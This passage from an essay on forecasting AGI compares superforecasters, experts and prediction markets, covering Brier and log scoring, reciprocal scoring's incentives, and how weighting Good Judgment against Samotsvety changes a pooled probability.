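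The study also checked whether people's forecasts for different years were consistent with a constant yearly chance. Most people raised their long-range forecasts by less than that chance implied, apparently because they stayed too close to their first answer. The nuclear specialists came closest to the implied figures and were also the most accurate. Good Judgment's panel shows no sign of raising its long-range forecasts too little. A constant yearly chance that gives 12% by 2043 would give 26% by 2070 and 39% by 2100, but the panel forecast 40% and 60%, presumably because it expected the yearly chance to rise.

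### One event can reverse a ranking

In 1997 Tetlock also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The specialists in nuclear proliferation gave an average chance of 5% within ten years, and the others gave 13%. No one used a nuclear weapon, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores as if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007. The specialists' Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. A single event would have reversed the ranking, and AGI arriving early could do the same to forecasters who considered it very unlikely.

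The Brier score makes this problem worse because it hardly penalizes errors about unlikely events until one of them happens. If a forecaster says 1% for events that have a 5% chance, their expected score is only 0.0016 worse than if they had said 5%, which is the square of the four-point error. The gap between superforecasters and untrained people in the first week of a tournament question was about 0.1 on the same scale. A superforecaster could therefore make this mistake for years and still rank at the top.

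Such errors matter for forecasts of near-term AGI. Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring when the aim is to avoid missing a catastrophe. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. If Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists, the XPT superforecasters, who gave this a 1% probability, would receive a penalty of 4.6, and the experts, who gave it 9%, would receive 2.4. Their Brier scores would be 0.98 and 0.83, a much smaller relative difference.

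Even a good record may not help people choose between long-range forecasts. The nuclear specialists had been more accurate about the first 25 years, but they put the chance of nuclear use within a century at 40%, close to everyone else's 42%, so giving them more weight would barely change the combined forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no link in the XPT between accuracy and forecasts of catastrophe.

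### Does accuracy carry over between subjects?

A study published in *PNAS* in October 2026 tests the carry-over between subjects on a much larger scale. Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues examined about a million forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus (the preprint was titled *The knowability of the future*). The first three are prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. The questions covered 12 subjects and periods from hours to years. According to Tabarrok's summary in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), events given a *p*% chance happened about *p*% of the time.

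The forecasts were already well calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026). Accuracy then improved mainly because forecasters got better at separating events that would happen from those that wouldn't. This supports the idea that calibration doesn't require detailed knowledge of the future, since a forecaster who knows little can stay close to the base rate, but people don't agree on a base rate for AGI.

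The study is also limited as evidence about AGI because its data cover ten years, too short a period to include a 20-year forecast that has come due, and because it measures whole platforms rather than selected superforecasters. The platforms consistently overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the chances of those involving elections.

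Superforecasters have mostly underestimated progress in AI, so the tendency of crowds to overestimate technological change doesn't show that superforecasters' AGI dates are too early. That tendency is an average across many technologies, which can hide errors in opposite directions.

In *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, Decker (2026) finds the enthusiasm for the *PNAS* study annoying because calibration alone doesn't make a market informative. Decker compared markets' Brier scores with those of other forecasts. The markets did well, and only sports betting consistently matched them. On geopolitics, they also beat Uppsala University's system for forecasting combat deaths. So markets add information, at least on the subjects Decker tested.

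Infectious disease is a harder case. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* reports that a crowd's probabilities were close to the actual frequencies, with a typical gap of about 7 percentage points, or 4 when similar forecasts were grouped together. But *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) reports that markets did worse than simple statistical models, and notes that market participants are self-selected and typically lack training in epidemiology. The two results are compatible, since a crowd can be well calibrated and still be less accurate than a simple model. Superforecasters could likewise be well calibrated about AGI without being more accurate than someone who extrapolates AI trends.

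In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls AI "a forecasting anomaly", a field where techniques that work everywhere else seem to fail. He writes that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI published a solution in September. One miss proves little, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but repeated misses in the same direction are more worrying. Alexander acknowledges that some experts see no anomaly.

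AI forecasting systems now roughly match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and they also underestimated AI progress. Career concerns and years of watching governments cope with crises don't directly affect these systems, which suggests that the cause is a shared method, such as relying on base rates, rather than superforecasters' temperament. But the systems were trained on human writing and may have inherited human opinions about AI.

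AI systems also show how easily forecasting skill can fail to carry over from one kind of question to another. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, than at ordinary ones, even though both kinds can cover the same subjects.

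### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check yet

The organisers of a tournament can't usefully promise a prize in 2100 to someone who makes a forecast in 2022. The XPT instead used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting another skilled group's answer. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. Two groups of skilled forecasters consider the same question without communicating.
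2. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median answer.
3. The organisers score each prediction by its distance from that median, for example with the squared gap.

If forecasters believe the other group is competent and trying hard, they should expect its median to be close to what the evidence supports, so the best way to predict that median is to study the evidence carefully. The organisers can pay the prizes within weeks, and careless or eccentric answers score badly.

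The method's weakness is that it rewards agreement, whether or not the agreed answer is right. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI by 2050 is 40% likely but expects the other group's median to be 20%. If the forecaster is right about the group, answering 20% earns a perfect score of 0, while an honest 40% earns a penalty of 0.04. If everyone in both groups reasons this way, they can all answer 20% and score perfectly while privately believing 40%. They could easily converge on the number in a well-known published forecast. The method also can't detect an error that both groups share, such as underestimating how much companies will spend on AI.

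Organisers can ask separately for each forecaster's own belief. This removes the temptation to answer falsely, but it also means forecasters aren't rewarded for answering carefully. The incentive may have helped the XPT superforecasters' dates for advanced AI to converge, but it can't fully explain this, because the AI experts' dates moved further apart.

*The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* argues that long-range tournament forecasts "read more like opinion polls" than predictions. Reciprocal scoring gives this criticism some support because it pays people to predict opinion. LEAP's version is less vulnerable because it scores some forecasts against the panel's later responses. The panel will have seen more evidence by then, so its members do better by anticipating the effect of that evidence than by repeating today's consensus. The later panel could still be wrong, however,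 and only events can show whether it is.

### Whom do forecasters trust?

Eli Lifland ranked sources by how much weight he would give their forecasts of AI risk, when he published Samotsvety's numbers in September 2022:

1. Individuals who seem to have great judgment and have spent a very long time on the question, such as Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith
2. Samotsvety's combined forecasts
3. A combined forecast from superforecasters
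4. AI experts who seem to have great judgment but haven't spent much time on such forecasts
5. Everything else, to which he gave little weight

Lifland admitted he was biased towards his own team. He was least sure where to rank the AI experts, who he thought might belong as high as second. He put Metaculus in the last group because the site encourages shallow forecasts on many questions, and he guessed that fewer than 20% of those who forecast AI there had put in as much work as it takes to read Carlsmith's report. He also put surveys of AI researchers in that group, because most researchers don't see forecasting powerful AI as their job. Lifland had one of the best scored forecasting records in this debate, yet he gave more weight to years of study and his own impression of someone's judgment than to a record like his.

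Carlsmith moved only slightly towards Good Judgment's panel, which had put the risk of catastrophe lower than he did. The written reviews hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters' bare numbers on long-term questions. But he accepted that he had to move somewhat, because a higher number from the panel would have made him more confident in his view, so a lower one had to make him less confident. The change was small partly because he had probably expected superforecasters to be less worried than he was.

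Carlsmith was also reluctant to defer to the superforecasters on the last step of the argument, whether permanently disempowering humanity would be an existential catastrophe, because he considers it largely a question of ethics. AGI forecasts have a similar problem, since forecasting skill can't settle what should count as AGI. Deferring also wouldn't always have made Carlsmith less concerned, because the superforecasters expected APS systems sooner than he did.

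Benjamin Todd discounted the XPT's 2022 forecasts partly because some of the forecasters' predictions about training compute had already proved wrong. Checking such predictions is a better test than a record in geopolitics because it tests the assumptions behind an AGI date and can be done before AGI arrives. A failed prediction is a reason to distrust the old forecast rather than the people who made it, because they may have corrected their assumptions since then.

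The best defence of superforecasters comes from Tetlock and colleagues, who argue that giving top forecasters no weight "implies absolute certainty" that some break with the past has made their record worthless. Someone who thinks AI has probably caused such a break should still allow for the possibility that it hasn't. The sceptics they describe worry more about false reassurance that an unknowable future is knowable than about missing a chance to improve forecasts. That is a good reason to distrust a precise date, but it doesn't justify ignoring a panel that says AGI by 2043 is unlikely. Anyone planning for AGI has to use some probability, and without the panel's they would usually rely on their own.

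### How much the weights matter

A weighted geometric mean of odds can combine Good Judgment's forecast with Samotsvety's. The calculation multiplies the natural logarithm of each team's odds by that team's weight, adds the results and converts the sum back to odds.

Good Judgment's panel gave AGI a 12% chance by 2043, and Samotsvety's January 2023 forecast implies roughly 50% by the same date. The two can be combined by taking a weighted average of the natural logarithms of their odds. Good Judgment's odds are 12/88, or 0.136, and their logarithm is −1.99. Samotsvety's odds are about 1, and their logarithm is about 0. If Good Judgment gets 75% of the weight, the average is 0.75 × −1.99 + 0.25 × 0 = −1.49. This corresponds to odds of 0.224 and a combined probability of 0.224/1.224, or about 18%.

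| Weight on Good Judgment | Weight on Samotsvety | Pooled, using Samotsvety's January 2023 forecast (about 50%) | Pooled, using its September 2022 forecast (32%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 18% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 27% | 20% |
| 25% | 75% | 38% | 26% |

The 18%, 27% and 38% cannot be read as probabilities of AGI, because one team forecast AI that can do any job and the other forecast AI that passes a Turing test. The figures show only how much the estimate depends on whom one trusts.

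The last column is a fairer comparison, because in September 2022 Samotsvety used nearly the same definition as Good Judgment. In that column, changing the weights moves the result by 10 percentage points rather than 20. But Good Judgment made its forecast eight months later, and by then Samotsvety might have given a higher figure even under the old definition.

Both teams' scores on short-term AI questions would be a better basis for the weights than their records in geopolitics, but Samotsvety did not plan to publish its forecasts about new language models.
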